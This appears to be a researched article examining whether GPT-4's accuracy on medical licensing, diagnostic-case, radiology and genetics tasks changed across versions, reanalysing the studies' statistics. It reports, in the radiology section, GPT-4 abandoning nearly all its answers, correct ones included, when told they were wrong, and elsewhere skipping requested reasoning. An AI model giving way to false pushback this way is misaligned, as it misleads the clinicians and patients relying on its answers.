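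GPT-4 also gave opinions on far fewer survey questions, falling from 97.6% of 1,506 questions in March to 22.1% in June, when it often objected that it had no personal opinions. Licensing questions look similar because they also list options, but they have correct answers. The study doesn't report how many medical questions GPT-4 refused to answer, so refusals are only a possible cause of a few lost marks.

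### Did GPT-4 stop reasoning?

The best-documented change in the June snapshot was that it often did not follow the request to think step by step. On the prime-number questions, the average reply fell from 638 characters in March to 4 in June, the length of "[No]". Asking for steps raised the March snapshot's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, but the June snapshot's only from 51.0% to 51.1%.

GPT-4's replies to the medical licensing questions averaged 58.5 characters in March and 57.7 in June, so a change in length doesn't explain the medical result in the same way. The figures, from the chart of reply lengths, also don't support the description of the June snapshot in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* as "much less verbose" on these questions. Naming an option and repeating its text can take more than 70 characters, so an average of 58 leaves almost no room for reasoning in either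 snapshot.

Chen and colleagues' published example agrees with the chart. The question is how vomiting has changed the potassium, chloride and bicarbonate levels of a 20-year-old female student with bulimia. Repeated vomiting removes stomach acid, which lowers potassium and chloride and raises bicarbonate. The March snapshot of GPT-4 chose the right option, while the June snapshot chose the option with lowered bicarbonate. Both answered in a single sentence, without the reasoning they were asked for. If that was typical, something other than skipped reasoning must have lowered GPT-4's medical score.

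GPT-3.5's replies to the same question show that the chosen letter can be a poor measure of medical knowledge. The March snapshot chose the right option and was marked correct, but it wrongly explained the raised bicarbonate as the body's response to acidosis (too much acid in the blood). Losing stomach acid causes the opposite, alkalosis. The June snapshot reasoned at length and gave a better explanation, correctly expecting alkalosis with raised bicarbonate, but it then picked the option in which bicarbonate was lowered and was marked wrong.

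### Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* in response to the first draft. They argued that all the draft's results were consistent with a change in behaviour and that none showed a loss of capability. The draft had no medical questions, so they did not assess the medical result, but their distinction between behaviour and capability matters when interpreting it.

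Narayanan and Kapoor objected to two of the four tasks. The draft had marked down the June snapshot for putting extra text around its code, but did not check whether the code was correct. Its prime-number test contained only primes, and Narayanan and Kapoor's own test on composites suggested that both snapshots were guessing. They confirmed that the June snapshot skipped the reasoning steps, but thought this hardly mattered, because the March snapshot would mostly list all the possible divisors and then state that none of them divided the number, without doing any division. In Scientific American, Kapoor speculated that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on fewer primes after March, which changed its default answer from "yes" to "no".

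The larger set that Chen and colleagues used in their revision, with 500 composites as well as the 500 primes, still showed a large fall:

| | March snapshot | June snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Primes identified, out of 500 | 488 | 12 |
| Composites identified, out of 500 | 352 | 499 |
| Overall accuracy | 84.0% | 51.1% |

Most of the new composites were very easy to identify, which weakens the set as a reply to the criticism, even though a model that always says "prime" would score only 50% on it. The researchers drew the composites at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67% of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. A crude rule that calls numbers with those endings composite and all others prime would correctly identify all 500 primes and about 337 of the composites. Its overall accuracy would be 83.7%, almost exactly what the March snapshot achieved.

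Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately excluded easy composites, using only products of two primes with no factor below 30. Only about 5% of the composites in that range qualify, so the two groups tested almost entirely different kinds of number. On a balanced set with only hard composites, both snapshots would score around 50%, the March one by calling nearly everything prime and the June one by calling nearly everything composite. Neither snapshot could do this harder test, but the March one was better at the test in which noticing the last digit was enough. The choice of composites explains nearly all of the disagreement about primes.

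The drop on another math task in the revised study is harder to explain away. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. Thirteen is happy, because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. The researchers asked how many happy numbers there were in each of 500 short intervals, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. The most common correct answer was right for only about a third of the intervals, so the March snapshot can't have reached 83.6% by always giving the same answer and must have done much of the arithmetic. The June snapshot nearly always answered 0 or 1, and the average reply shrank from about 2,160 characters in March to 10 in June.

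Even so, the happy-number result doesn't show that GPT-4 lost the ability to do the arithmetic. Without the request to think step by step, the March snapshot scored 27.0% and the June snapshot 32.0%. With the request, the June snapshot did much worse than the March one because it didn't write out the steps. A more forceful prompt might have restored the old accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction therefore still holds, but anyone who used the step-by-step prompt did lose accuracy, and better test questions wouldn't have changed that.

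Chen and colleagues describe only one prompt for the medical questions, so GPT-4's results can't be compared with and without asking the model to reason step by step. A small drop between snapshots so close in time is more likely to be a change in behaviour than a loss of ability, but one prompt isn't enough to show which it was.

### Why this matters to a doctor

A change in behaviour can still do harm. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* points out that prompts people have worked hard to fit to their task can stop working when the model's behaviour changes. Kathy McKeown, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Scientific American the same thing. Her colleague Vishal Misra, who had built software on GPT, described coming to trust a certain behaviour "and then the behavior changes without you knowing".

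A hospital might have tested a prompt on exam-style questions in May 2023, using the alias "gpt-4", and been satisfied with the results. When OpenAI moved the alias to the June snapshot, about one in eight answers would have changed. Some of the new answers would have been better, but nobody at the hospital would have checked any of them. The total score would have fallen by only four points, making the change look much smaller than it was.

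Changes in format and length can also do harm. If the hospital's software looked for a fixed phrase, it might have discarded a correct answer or shown an error, as LangChain did. A doctor who sees only the conclusion is less likely to catch a mistake than one who can read the reasoning, although the reasoning may be wrong even when the answer is right, as in GPT-3.5's explanation of the bulimia case.

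A hospital using GPT-4 could have avoided an unexpected change in the model's behavior by requesting the gpt-4-0314 snapshot by name. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2023 that OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months, but OpenAI eventually scheduled this one to shut down in March 2026, which would have given the hospital almost three years to test a replacement.

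## Published diagnostic case reports tested on two versions

*On the limitations of large language models in clinical diagnosis* (Reese, Danis and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 75 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model had to suggest diagnoses without the answer options that a licensing question provides. Its suggestions included the correct diagnosis in 29 cases (38.7%) in July 2023 and in 19 (25.3%) when it was given the same text in late August. Reese's group attributed the July answers to the March 2023 snapshot and the August answers to the June one.

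The reports are the case records of Massachusetts General Hospital, which the journal has published since 1923. In each one, doctors describe a patient, a discussant works through the possible diagnoses, and a pathology result establishes the final diagnosis. Researchers have tested diagnostic software on these cases since the 1950s.

### The prompts and the scale

Reese's group mainly wanted to know whether GPT-4 could work from information that a hospital could send it. A published case report is a polished narrative that would take hours or days to write from ordinary medical notes, and privacy rules would prevent a hospital from sending it to OpenAI. So the group wrote software that picks out a patient's signs and symptoms, translates them into a standard vocabulary, and puts them into template sentences about what the patient did and didn't have. They compared these stripped-down prompts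 with the original narratives.

Every prompt began with the same instructions, which the group took from an earlier study of the same case series, *Accuracy of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model in a Complex Diagnostic Challenge* (Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman, 2023). The instructions asked for the specific diagnosis instead of a broad category and told GPT-4 that it did not need to explain its reasoning. The June snapshot's tendency to skip requested steps therefore can't explain a lower score here.

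The graders gave each list of suggestions a score:

- 5 if it included the actual diagnosis
- 4 if it included something very close but not exact
- 3 for something closely related that might have helped
- 2 for something related but unlikely to help
- 0 if nothing was close

(The scale has no 1.) Only a 5 counts as a correct diagnosis in these results:

| Prompt | Run | Correct diagnosis listed | Correct diagnosis ranked first |
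|---|---|---|---|
| Original narrative | July | 29 of 75 | 17.3% |
| Original narrative | August | 16 of 75 | 10.6% |
| Original narrative, version comparison | August | 19 of 75 | not reported |
| Extracted features, periods in random order | July | 8 of 75 | 4.0% |
| Extracted features, periods in time order | August | 8 of 75 | 5.3% |
| Extracted features plus history added by hand | August | 10 of 75 | 10.6% |

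The form of the prompt affected GPT-4's score more than the date did. In July, it made 21 fewer correct diagnoses from extracted features than from the narrative, twice the fall in the narrative score between July and August. With extracted features, it made 8 correct diagnoses in both months. This is weak evidence that the two versions were equally good, because a score of 8 could not fall much and the August prompts put the patient's history in chronological order, which may have helped.

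### Sixteen or nineteen?

The paper gives two results for the narrative prompts in August, 16 and 19, and doesn't explain the difference. One case failed to run and received a 0, which could explain at most one of the three missing diagnoses. The text dates both results to 29 August, but the caption of the chart comparing the versions gives 25 August. Perhaps the group ran the narratives twice that week, or graded one set of answers twice.

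This small discrepancy makes a surprising difference to the statistics. Someone who treated 29 and 19 as results from separate sets of 75 cases would get a z of about 1.75, and chance would produce a difference at least that large 8% of the time. With McNemar's test, the result depends on how many cases GPT-4 got right both times. Call that number *k*. Then 29 − *k* cases went from right to wrong and 19 − *k* from wrong to right, which makes 48 − 2*k* discordant pairs, and (ignoring the minus sign)

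z = 10 / √(48 − 2*k*)

This reaches 1.96 when there are 26 or fewer discordant pairs, which means *k* is at least 11. Under the stricter exact coin-toss calculation, *k* must be at least 14. If GPT-4's successes in July and August had been unrelated, it would have got about 7 cases right both times. The true overlap must be higher because some cases are much easier than others, but the paper doesn't report it.

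If GPT-4 answered 16 cases correctly in August, the fall is 13 cases. That fall would be significant if GPT-4 got at least one case right both times, or at least four by the exact calculation. Whether the result is doubtful or fairly secure therefore depends on three cases that nobody has explained.

Reese and colleagues posted the February 2024 version of their preprint six months after the August run, and it still contains both numbers. They also deposited their prompts and GPT-4's output on Zenodo, a public archive for research data. They say the deposit covers all 75 cases and each type of prompt, but not whether it includes the July and August narrative answers separately. If it does, anyone could quickly count the cases that one version diagnosed correctly and the other didn't.

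### How much would an unchanged model vary?

Reese's group left measuring how much GPT-4's answers varied from run to run to future work, partly because free-text answers are hard to compare. For example, "pregnancy associated cardiomyopathy" and "cardiomyopathy during pregnancy" are the same diagnosis, but a program that compared the words would count them as different.

*Computerized diagnostic decision support systems*, another diagnostic study, gives a rough idea of the variation between runs. In five runs of ChatGPT-4 with identical prompts, the share of cases with the correct diagnosis among the first ten suggestions stayed between 69% and 72.1%, although the lists changed a great deal. Compared with the first run, the correct diagnosis moved up in 63 rankings, moved down in 56 and stayed in the same place in 82.

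If those 201 rankings represent 201 cases, and the scores of Reese's group varied to a similar degree, two runs of an unchanged model on 75 cases would typically differ by about two correct diagnoses. The gap between 16 and 19 would then be unremarkable, while a fall of ten would be very unlikely to happen by chance. The comparison is a loose one, because the cases and prompts were different and five runs are few. Still, it makes me-too explanations based on luck alone hard to accept, and leaves a change in the model, the settings or the grading as the likelier causes. (The methods section gives no temperature setting for either date.)

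Grading is a serious possibility, because much of the fall consists of near misses:

| Score | July | August |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (actual diagnosis listed) | 29 | 19 |
| 2 to 4 (something close or related) | 25 | 31 |
| 0 (nothing close) | 21 | 25 |

There were ten fewer 5s in August but only four more 0s, so the number of partial scores rose by a net six. Graders have the most discretion when choosing between a 5 and a 4. Reese's group asked, for example, whether "Castleman's disease" should count when the answer is idiopathic multicentric Castleman's disease, or whether "relapsed acute myeloid leukemia" is enough when the full diagnosis also specifies the mutations.

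Experienced doctors disagree about such cases. The two main graders in the study by Kanjee and colleagues gave the same score to only 46 of 70 lists (66%), with a kappa of 0.57. Reese's group settled disagreements by discussion, but they may still have applied different standards in July and in August. They don't report mixing the two sets of answers or hiding the dates from the graders. The number of graders is also unclear, because they give it as two in one sentence of the methods section and three in another.

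### Which version answered in July?

The July run took place on 5 July 2023, eight days after OpenAI was due to move the "gpt-4" alias to the June snapshot. Reese's group gave the version as gpt-4-0314, the March snapshot, but also wrote that the API "allows use only of the most current model version". These statements can't both be true, because the June snapshot had been out for three weeks by 5 July.

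The statement about the API is wrong. OpenAI had told developers in June that they could keep using the March snapshot by putting its dated name in their requests, and on 20 July it extended support for that snapshot until at least June 2024. The group could have sent the same prompts to both snapshots on the same day in August.

The interpretation of the July result depends on the model name in the requests, which the paper doesn't give. If the group requested gpt-4-0314, the labels are right and the study compares two versions. If they requested "gpt-4", and OpenAI had moved the alias on schedule, both runs used the June snapshot. The fall from 29 to 19 would then show how much a single version's score can change when researchers run and grade the test twice, rather than a difference between versions.

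The mistaken sentence about the API makes the second possibility more plausible, because researchers who believed they couldn't choose a version had little reason to name one. But they may have set the dated name in July and misunderstood the API later, or written the sentence carelessly. The size of the fall is slight evidence that the labels are correct, because an unchanged model would probably not solve ten fewer cases by chance, but a change in grading could also have caused the fall.

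No statistical test can detect a misidentified model version. Testing 750 cases instead of 75 would only measure the wrong comparison more precisely. A log of the requests would show which versions were tested.

A study can also hide a real change by treating two versions as one. Ríos-Hoyo, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid*, tested the undated "gpt-4" on 75 cases from the same series, published between January 2022 and November 2023. They must have run the latest cases after "gpt-4" was due to start pointing to a newer version, but they don't say when they ran their queries. If they ran the older cases in the spring of 2023, their single score for GPT-4 combines results from two versions.

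### Why Kanjee's group found 64%

GPT-4 did far better in the study by Kanjee and colleagues, which supplied the instructions. Its list included the correct diagnosis in 45 of 70 cases (64%) and ranked it first in 27 (39%). Kanjee's group published on 15 June 2023, two days after OpenAI released the June snapshot, so they almost certainly tested an earlier version. Comparing their 64% with the 25% that Reese's group reported for August would suggest that GPT-4 had become much worse over the summer.

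But Reese's group got only 38.7% in July, supposedly from the March snapshot, so most of that gap must come from something other than a new version. They describe their July results as similar to those of Kanjee's group in one passage and as less good in another. The second description is correct. Kanjee's group did report a similar figure, 39%, but it was the share of cases with the right diagnosis in first place, and Reese's group got 17.3% on that measure.

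The most obvious difference between the two studies is how much text they gave GPT-4. Kanjee's group pasted in everything up to the discussant's response. Reese's group used only the first speaker's part, reasoning that a diagnosis is most valuable early on, when it can guide further tests. In one case, the first doctor introduces a 48-year-old woman with lesions in her lungs and liver. A second doctor then describes her chest radiograph, which shows faint nodules mainly in the upper lungs. GPT-4 would have received this description in the earlier study but not the later one, and in the radiology quizzes such written findings more than doubled its score. Later models also seem to depend heavily on complete information. TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds* describes a Mass General Brigham study in which language models named the correct final diagnosis more than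 90% of the time when they had comprehensive patient data, but usually failed to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses.

The choice of cases can explain only a little of the difference between the two scores. Kanjee's group started with 80 cases and dropped four that weren't diagnostic puzzles and six that were too long for a single chat. Reese's group kept 75 of the 80. If those 75 included all 70 of Kanjee's cases, and GPT-4 would have failed the other five, the earlier score would drop only from 45 out of 70 (64%) to 45 out of 75 (60%).

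Different graders could account for more of the difference. Both groups used the same scale, but agreement within one team was as low as 66%, so two teams might easily disagree in several cases about whether an answer deserves a 5. Nobody has had one panel grade both sets of answers, so the effect of the graders can't be separated from that of the missing text.

The result from Ríos-Hoyo and colleagues suggests that the text matters more. They also gave GPT-4 the presentation up to the discussant's review, omitting only text that referred to figures and tables, and it listed the correct diagnosis 68% of the time. At least some of those answers probably came from the June snapshot, which scored 21% or 25% with the shorter text.

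The apparent direction of drift can also depend on the measure. GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 22% of the cases tested by Ríos-Hoyo's group, compared with 39% for Kanjee's group, so it appeared to have become much worse on this measure even though it had improved slightly on the other. The prompts may be responsible, since Kanjee's group asked for diagnoses in order of probability, while Ríos-Hoyo's group asked GPT-4 to start with the one that best explained all the features and to include rare diseases where they fitted.

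### Eriksen's five runs on 38 cases

Eriksen and colleagues in Denmark avoided two of these problems by using multiple-choice cases and running each one five times. They gave GPT-4 the full text of 38 difficult cases that a medical journal had published online between 2017 and 2023, each with six possible diagnoses. The March 2023 version chose the correct diagnosis in 21.8 cases on average (57%), according to Hagen's *GPT-4 outperformed 99.98% of simulated human readers in diagnosing complex clinical cases*. The journal's readers, who had cast almost 250,000 votes, averaged 13.7 (36%), and random guessing would get about six right.

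The researchers also tested more than one version and found "the newest version performing slightly worse". Hagen gives no score for that version and doesn't say whether it also had five runs per case. Reese's group found a change in the same direction. Lenient or strict grading of free-text answers can't explain the difference Hagen reports, because the model had to pick from six options.

Repeated runs can separate a change in the model from random variation. If the old version gets a case right in all five runs and the new version gets it wrong in all five, chance is an unlikely explanation. A drop from three correct runs to two is only weak evidence of a change. With a single run of each version, both cases could show the same change from right to wrong. Averaging five runs also cuts the random variation in the total score by a little more than half.

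However, running 38 cases five times provides less information than running 190 different cases. With enough runs, researchers could establish almost exactly how the two versions perform on these 38 patients, but they would still know little about how the versions perform on other patients. The March version scored 57%, but if the 38 cases are treated as a sample of similar ones, its accuracy on such cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 73%. A small decline could come from two or three patients whose diseases the newer version happened to handle badly.

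A single run of each version would be even less informative. For the exact McNemar test to give a significant result, at least six cases would have to change, all in the same direction. Six cases are 16% of the set, so a comparison this small could not confirm a four-point fall like the one on the licensing questions.

The small sample also limits what the study can show about contamination. The March version scored 52.7% on cases published up to its training cutoff and 75% on later ones, which the researchers took as a sign that GPT-4 hadn't simply memorised the answers. But those percentages and the overall average imply that there were about 30 older cases and 8 newer ones, so the 75% is six out of eight.

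## Radiology examination questions repeated over weeks and months

Eriksen's 38 cases were too few to reveal a small change in GPT-4, and graders can disagree about whether an open-ended diagnosis is correct. Multiple-choice radiology exams reduce both problems. Three groups gave GPT-4 the same exam questions two or three times between March 2023 and early 2024. Their results were fairly similar, but one group called GPT-4's accuracy reliable, another reported no change, and news coverage of the third described a decline.

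Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Reliability, Repeatability, Robustness, and Confidence of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4*, gave ChatGPT 150 text-only questions three times. They waited at least a month before the second attempt and a week before the third. GPT-4 got 121, 117 and 115 right, which was not a significant difference (P = .42). They concluded that GPT-4 was "reliably accurate" but had "poor repeatability".

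In *Performance of GPT-4 on the American College of Radiology In-training Examination* (2024), Payne, Purohit and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 106 questions from the 2022 edition of a yearly exam for radiologists in training. GPT-4 got 62 right. When the group repeated the questions several months later, GPT-4 chose a different answer to 27 of them, but its accuracy did not change.

Mitul Gupta and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin tested four chatbots on 172 practice questions for the same exam, once a month from November 2023 to January 2024. GPT-4 scored 82%, then 77%, then 74%. AuntMinnie introduced the study as showing that language models "decrease in accuracy over time", and *New Study Examines Short-Term Consistency of Large Language Models in Radiology* (Hall, 2024) led with GPT-4's eight-point fall.

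| | Krishna and colleagues | Payne and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 150 | 106 | 172 |
| GPT-4's accuracy | 80.6%, 78.0%, 76.7% | 58.5%, then no change | 82%, 77%, 74% |
| Answers that changed | 23.3% at least once in three attempts | 25.5% | 24%, then 15% |
| Researchers' description | accurate, poorly repeatable | no change in accuracy, very variable answers | fluctuating accuracy, limited reliability |

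(Payne's scores are lower because most of the questions included images. GPT-4 got 80.0% of the text-only questions right and 45.4% of the others.)

### A fall of six questions

GPT-4 got six fewer questions right on the third attempt in Krishna's study than on the first. To judge that fall with McNemar's test, we need to know how many answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends the exact binomial version of the test for detecting decline.

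A net fall of six questions would be statistically significant only if almost all the changed answers had gone from right to wrong. If six had gone from right to wrong and none the other way, chance would produce a change that large in either direction 3% of the time. With seven against one, the figure is 7%. *When LLMs get significantly worse* counts only declines, which halves these probabilities and would make seven against one significant. But this more lenient test is fair only if the researchers decided in advance to look for a decline and would have ignored an improvement.

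The abstract doesn't give the number of discordant pairs, but the P value makes it possible to estimate it. Cochran's Q extends McNemar's test to three or more runs. For three runs it is

Q = (3 × the sum of the squared scores − the square of their total) / *m*

where *m* is the number of questions the model got right on some runs and wrong on others. GPT-4's scores of 121, 117 and 115 give Q = 56/*m*. If the reported .42 comes from this test, *m* must be 32. That fits well with the 35 questions on which GPT-4 changed its answer at least once.

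A question with mixed results over three attempts, such as right, right, wrong, differs in two of the three possible pairs of attempts. The 32 questions with mixed results therefore produced 64 differences, or about 21 per pair. Suppose 22 questions changed between the first and third attempts, 14 for the worse and 8 for the better. Then z is −1.28, and chance would produce a difference at least that large about 20% of the time, or 29% by the exact calculation.

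This is weak evidence for either a decline or stability. With 22 discordant pairs, the true change could plausibly be anything from a two-point rise to a ten-point fall. 150 questions are too few to support the conclusion "reliably accurate", and Krishna's group couldn't rule out a fall as large as the eight points in Gupta's study.

In the same study, GPT-3.5 fell from 104 correct answers to 95 and then 91. A test across all three attempts gave P = .06, so the group reported no difference. By the same reasoning as for GPT-4, about 31 answers probably changed between correct and incorrect from the first attempt to the last, and a net fall of 13 correct answers among those 31 would be significant. A researcher who noticed the falling scores and then compared only the first and last attempts could have reported that GPT-3.5 had got worse.

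### 450 questions entered three times

Repeating a test over a shorter period gives a better idea of ordinary variation. Funk, Hoch and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT's Response Consistency*, tested ChatGPT on 450 questions from Amboss, a question bank for medical students, between 22 July and 18 August 2023. One examiner entered each question three times, with a new chat for each question and no added instructions. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, 85.8% and 84.9%, which did not differ significantly (Cochran's Q, P = .571).

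| Times GPT-4 was right, out of three | Questions |
|---|---|
| Three | 350 |
| Two | 41 |
| One | 25 |
| None | 34 |

GPT-4 answered 66 questions correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others, so about 44 questions, or one in ten, changed between right and wrong from one round to another. If those changes were random, the scores of two rounds would typically differ by the square root of 44, or between six and seven questions (1.5 percentage points).

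At the same rate, about 15 answers on a 150-question exam would change between right and wrong, and the number correct would typically differ by four. The fall of six in Krishna's study is then unremarkable. On Gupta's 172 questions, the typical difference would also be about four, but GPT-4's score fell by 13 or 14. The Amboss questions were not about radiology, and GPT-4's answers may vary more on specialist material. They apparently did in Krishna's study, where about 14% changed between right and wrong from one attempt to the next. Even at that rate, a fall of 13 or 14 would be large.

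GPT-4's Amboss scores also fell at both steps, but by only seven questions out of 450 in total. Even if nothing had changed, three different scores would fall steadily one time in six, because all six possible orders would be equally likely.

The falls in the Krishna, Amboss and Gupta studies are harder to dismiss when taken together. If the order of GPT-4's scores were random in each study, they would fall at both steps in all three only once in 216 times. But the pattern was noticed after the results were known, and this calculation ignores the size of the falls. Combining the first and last rounds of the Krishna and Amboss studies gives a net fall of 13 among roughly 66 discordant pairs, and a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 11% of the time. A small real decline is possible, but most of the evidence for a substantial one has to come from Gupta's data.

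### Four models over three months

| | November 2023 | December 2023 | January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82% | 77% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71% | 58% | 62% |
| Google Bard | 76% | 70% | 74% |
| Claude | 70% | 72% | 73% |

The news reports give no significance test for GPT-4's fall. The rounded percentages imply that it got 141 questions right in November and 127 or 128 in January. A net fall of 13 would be significant by the exact test if at most 37 questions changed between right and wrong, and a fall of 14 would be significant if at most 44 did.

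Hall's mismatch rates show that GPT-4 changed about 41 answers between November and December and about 26 between December and January. The test requires a comparison of November with January, which the news reports leave out. In the worst case, no question changed twice and every change was between right and wrong. That would make 67 discordant pairs, and chance would produce a fall or rise this large 9% to 11% of the time. The real number of discordant pairs is almost certainly lower, because a question that GPT-4 finds difficult is likely to change more than once, and some changes are from one wrong answer to another. GPT-4's fall, taken alone, was therefore probably statistically significant.

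But GPT-4's fall shouldn't be judged alone, because four models and three pairs of months make twelve possible comparisons. If these were independent and no model had changed, there would be a 46% chance that at least one would look significant. The comparisons overlap, so the real chance is somewhat lower. The Bonferroni correction, which is common and rather strict, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. GPT-4's fall would then be significant only if no more than 19 to 22 answers, about an eighth of the set, had changed between right and wrong. It would pass this test at the Amboss rate of change but narrowly fail at the rate in Krishna's study.

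Chance can also easily produce a steady trend in at least one of four models. An unchanged model's three scores will rise steadily or fall steadily one time in three, so the chance that at least one of four unchanged models will show such a trend is 80%. In Gupta's study, GPT-4's scores fell steadily and Claude's rose steadily.

The coverage focused on GPT-4, which had the highest average score, but GPT-3.5 fell further, losing 13 points in a single month and then regaining four. Average accuracy across all four models fell from about 75% to 69%, then rose to 71%. "Decrease in accuracy over time" describes GPT-4 well, GPT-3.5 and Bard only in part, and Claude not at all. The researchers also wrote that performance "fluctuated over time and across models", which fits the table better, though they warned of the risk of "model deterioration".

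Gupta's group also divided the questions by subject. AuntMinnie reports significant differences in four of twelve subspecialties, with P values from .007 to .0225. None of the four would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for twelve tests. But chance alone would usually produce one significant result or none, so some of these differences are probably real. The subspecialty results don't show when or why GPT-4's overall score fell.

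### What could have lowered Gupta's scores

OpenAI may well have replaced the model during the study. GPT-4 Turbo came out on 6 November 2023, and ChatGPT probably began using it around then, so Gupta's first test could have used an older version than the later two. GPT-4's mismatch rates are consistent with this. Krishna and colleagues report a kappa of 0.78 across their attempts, which means that about 16% of answers to four-option questions changed between one attempt and another. Gupta's mismatch rate was similar between December and January, at 15%, but higher between November and December, at 24%, as one would expect if a new version had arrived in between.

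The researchers interpreted the falling mismatch rates differently, as a hint that the models could become more consistent with further development, but two intervals are too few to tell. Claude's mismatch rate fell even further, from 31% to 14%, and its accuracy rose by only two points in the month when it changed nearly a third of its answers. So GPT-4's high mismatch rate in the first interval doesn't by itself explain its fall in accuracy.

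The scores may also have fallen because someone entered the questions differently in the second month. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Bard all did worse in December than in November, and because Bard came from Google, a change at OpenAI couldn't explain all three declines. *Performance of GPT-4 with Vision on Text- and Image-based ACR Diagnostic Radiology* (2024) tested several prompts on questions from the same exam series between September 2023 and March 2024. Asking the model to reason step by step beat the other prompts by 6.1 to 8.9 points on the text-based questions, according to HealthDay's *GPT-4 With Vision Has Poor Accuracy for Image-Based Radiology Questions*, so even a small change in the instructions might account for part of an eight-point fall. Gupta's group used the same questions each month but acknowledged that it hadn't studied the effect of prompting.

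Health Imaging's *Experts highlight 'significant concerns' with fluctuating accuracy of popular large language models* quotes the group's suggestion that "drift" may contribute to false responses, but the term doesn't distinguish between a new model version, a different prompt and chance.

### The same score from different answers

Payne and colleagues found that many answers changed while the score stayed steady, as Chen and colleagues had found with GPT-3.5 on the licensing questions. If Payne's two scores were identical, equal numbers of the 27 changed answers went from wrong to right and from right to wrong, at most 13 each way, and the rest went from one wrong option to another. GPT-4 got 44 of the 106 questions wrong the first time, so many of the changes could have been of that last kind.

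"No change" may also mean only that the difference wasn't significant. If 26 answers had switched between right and wrong, GPT-4 could have lost a net eight correct answers, or 7.5 percentage points, without the drop being significant. Payne's result therefore doesn't contradict Gupta's. A 2025 follow-up by some of the same researchers points towards stability, though. In *Performance Comparison of Cutting-Edge Large Language Models on the ACR In-Training Examination*, Young, Paloka and colleagues report that GPT-4 answered 63 of 106 questions correctly (59.4%), one more than in the first test. They also report 69.8% for GPT-4o, the same score as in another group's study, *Comparative Analysis of ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Advanced Performance on Diagnostic Radiology In-Training*. Matching totals don't show whether the models gave the same answers.

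A stable total score may be enough for comparing models, but a clinician usually asks about a patient only once and needs that answer to be right. In the Amboss study, 47% of GPT-4's wrong answers were to questions that it got right in another round. A clinician who received one of those wrong answers could not have known that asking again might have produced the correct one. David Ballard, a radiologist quoted in AuntMinnie's *ChatGPT does well on board-style exam but shows poor repeatability*, was concerned about patients who ask a chatbot several times and get different answers, although the inconsistency at least gives those patients a reason to be suspicious.

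GPT-4's stated confidence did little to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. On its third attempt in Krishna's study, it rated its confidence at 8 or more out of 10 for 27 of its 35 wrong answers. In Payne's study, its average confidence was 87.1% when it was right and 84.0% when it was wrong. Challenging its answers didn't help distinguish them either. Krishna's group told GPT-4 three times on every question that its choice was incorrect and asked for another. After a challenge, it changed its answer on 146 of the 150 questions, including nearly all of those it had got right. *Performance of ChatGPT in Radiology* reports that it changed its answer on all 150 after repeated challenges.

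Asking again in a new chat is a better check, mainly because answers that differ are more likely to be wrong. Taking the most common of three answers would have raised GPT-4's Amboss score only from 85.7% to about 87%. But the most common answer was right at least 91% of the time when all three agreed, compared with at most 62% when they didn't.

In *Performance of Large Language Models on Diagnostic Radiology Board–Style Questions*, Aziz, Stewart and colleagues ran 161 text-only questions three times through OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians. It gave the same answers every time, including the same wrong ones (a kappa of 1.00). Its agreement with the answer key was 0.858, so it was probably wrong on about one question in ten.

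## Classifying clinical text: run-to-run variation against change over time

The radiology exam studies had only two or three runs each, weeks or months apart, so they could not separate a change in GPT-4 from ordinary variation between runs. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, set out to measure both by running one test of GPT-4 many times. *Using GPT-4 Prompts to Determine Whether Articles Contain Functional Evidence* (Aronson, Machini and colleagues, 2023) described the method and an early result. The group published the results of the repeated runs in *NEJM AI* on 8 August 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

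### Two prompts and 72 articles

When a genetic testing laboratory finds an unusual variant in a patient's gene, specialists search the literature for functional evidence, meaning experiments that show whether the variant changes how the protein works. This search is slow and expensive, so Aronson's group wanted to know whether GPT-4 could find the useful articles.

Their software converted each article to plain text, without the figures, and sent it to GPT-4 through Microsoft's Azure service with the temperature at 0. The first prompt asked whether the article reported functional tests of the variant and, if so, what they found. Because articles name the same variant in different ways, the software repeated this prompt with up to three different names, stopping at the first positive answer. A second prompt asked GPT-4 to classify the evidence as pathogenic (harmful), benign, intermediate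 or inconclusive. A program read the replies by searching for set phrases.

Repeating a question until GPT-4 gives a positive answer makes false positives more likely. If GPT-4 had an independent 5% chance of wrongly reporting evidence on each attempt, allowing up to three attempts would produce a false positive in about 14% of articles without evidence.

The group developed the prompts on 45 articles and tested them on 72 others, each paired with one variant. A geneticist or genetic counsellor had labelled every pair. Of the 72 articles, 47 contained functional evidence and 25 didn't. The 2023 draft gives the second figure as 26, which would make 73 articles in total. In the draft, a long-context version of the June 2023 snapshot identified 41 of the 47 articles with evidence, a sensitivity of 87.2%. It labelled the evidence pathogenic in 15 of those 41 articles and was right about 11, a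 positive predictive value of 73.3%.

For the journal article, the group repeated the test on a series of dates with GPT-4, GPT-4 with vision and GPT-4 Turbo. The scores varied between consecutive runs as well as between dates, and the last 20 runs were steadier than the earlier ones:

| Last 20 runs | Average | Standard deviation | Equivalent in articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles with evidence that GPT-4 found | 92.2% | 2.0 points | about 1 in 47 |
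| "Pathogenic" labels that were correct | 74.0% | 5.0 points | about 1 in 15 |

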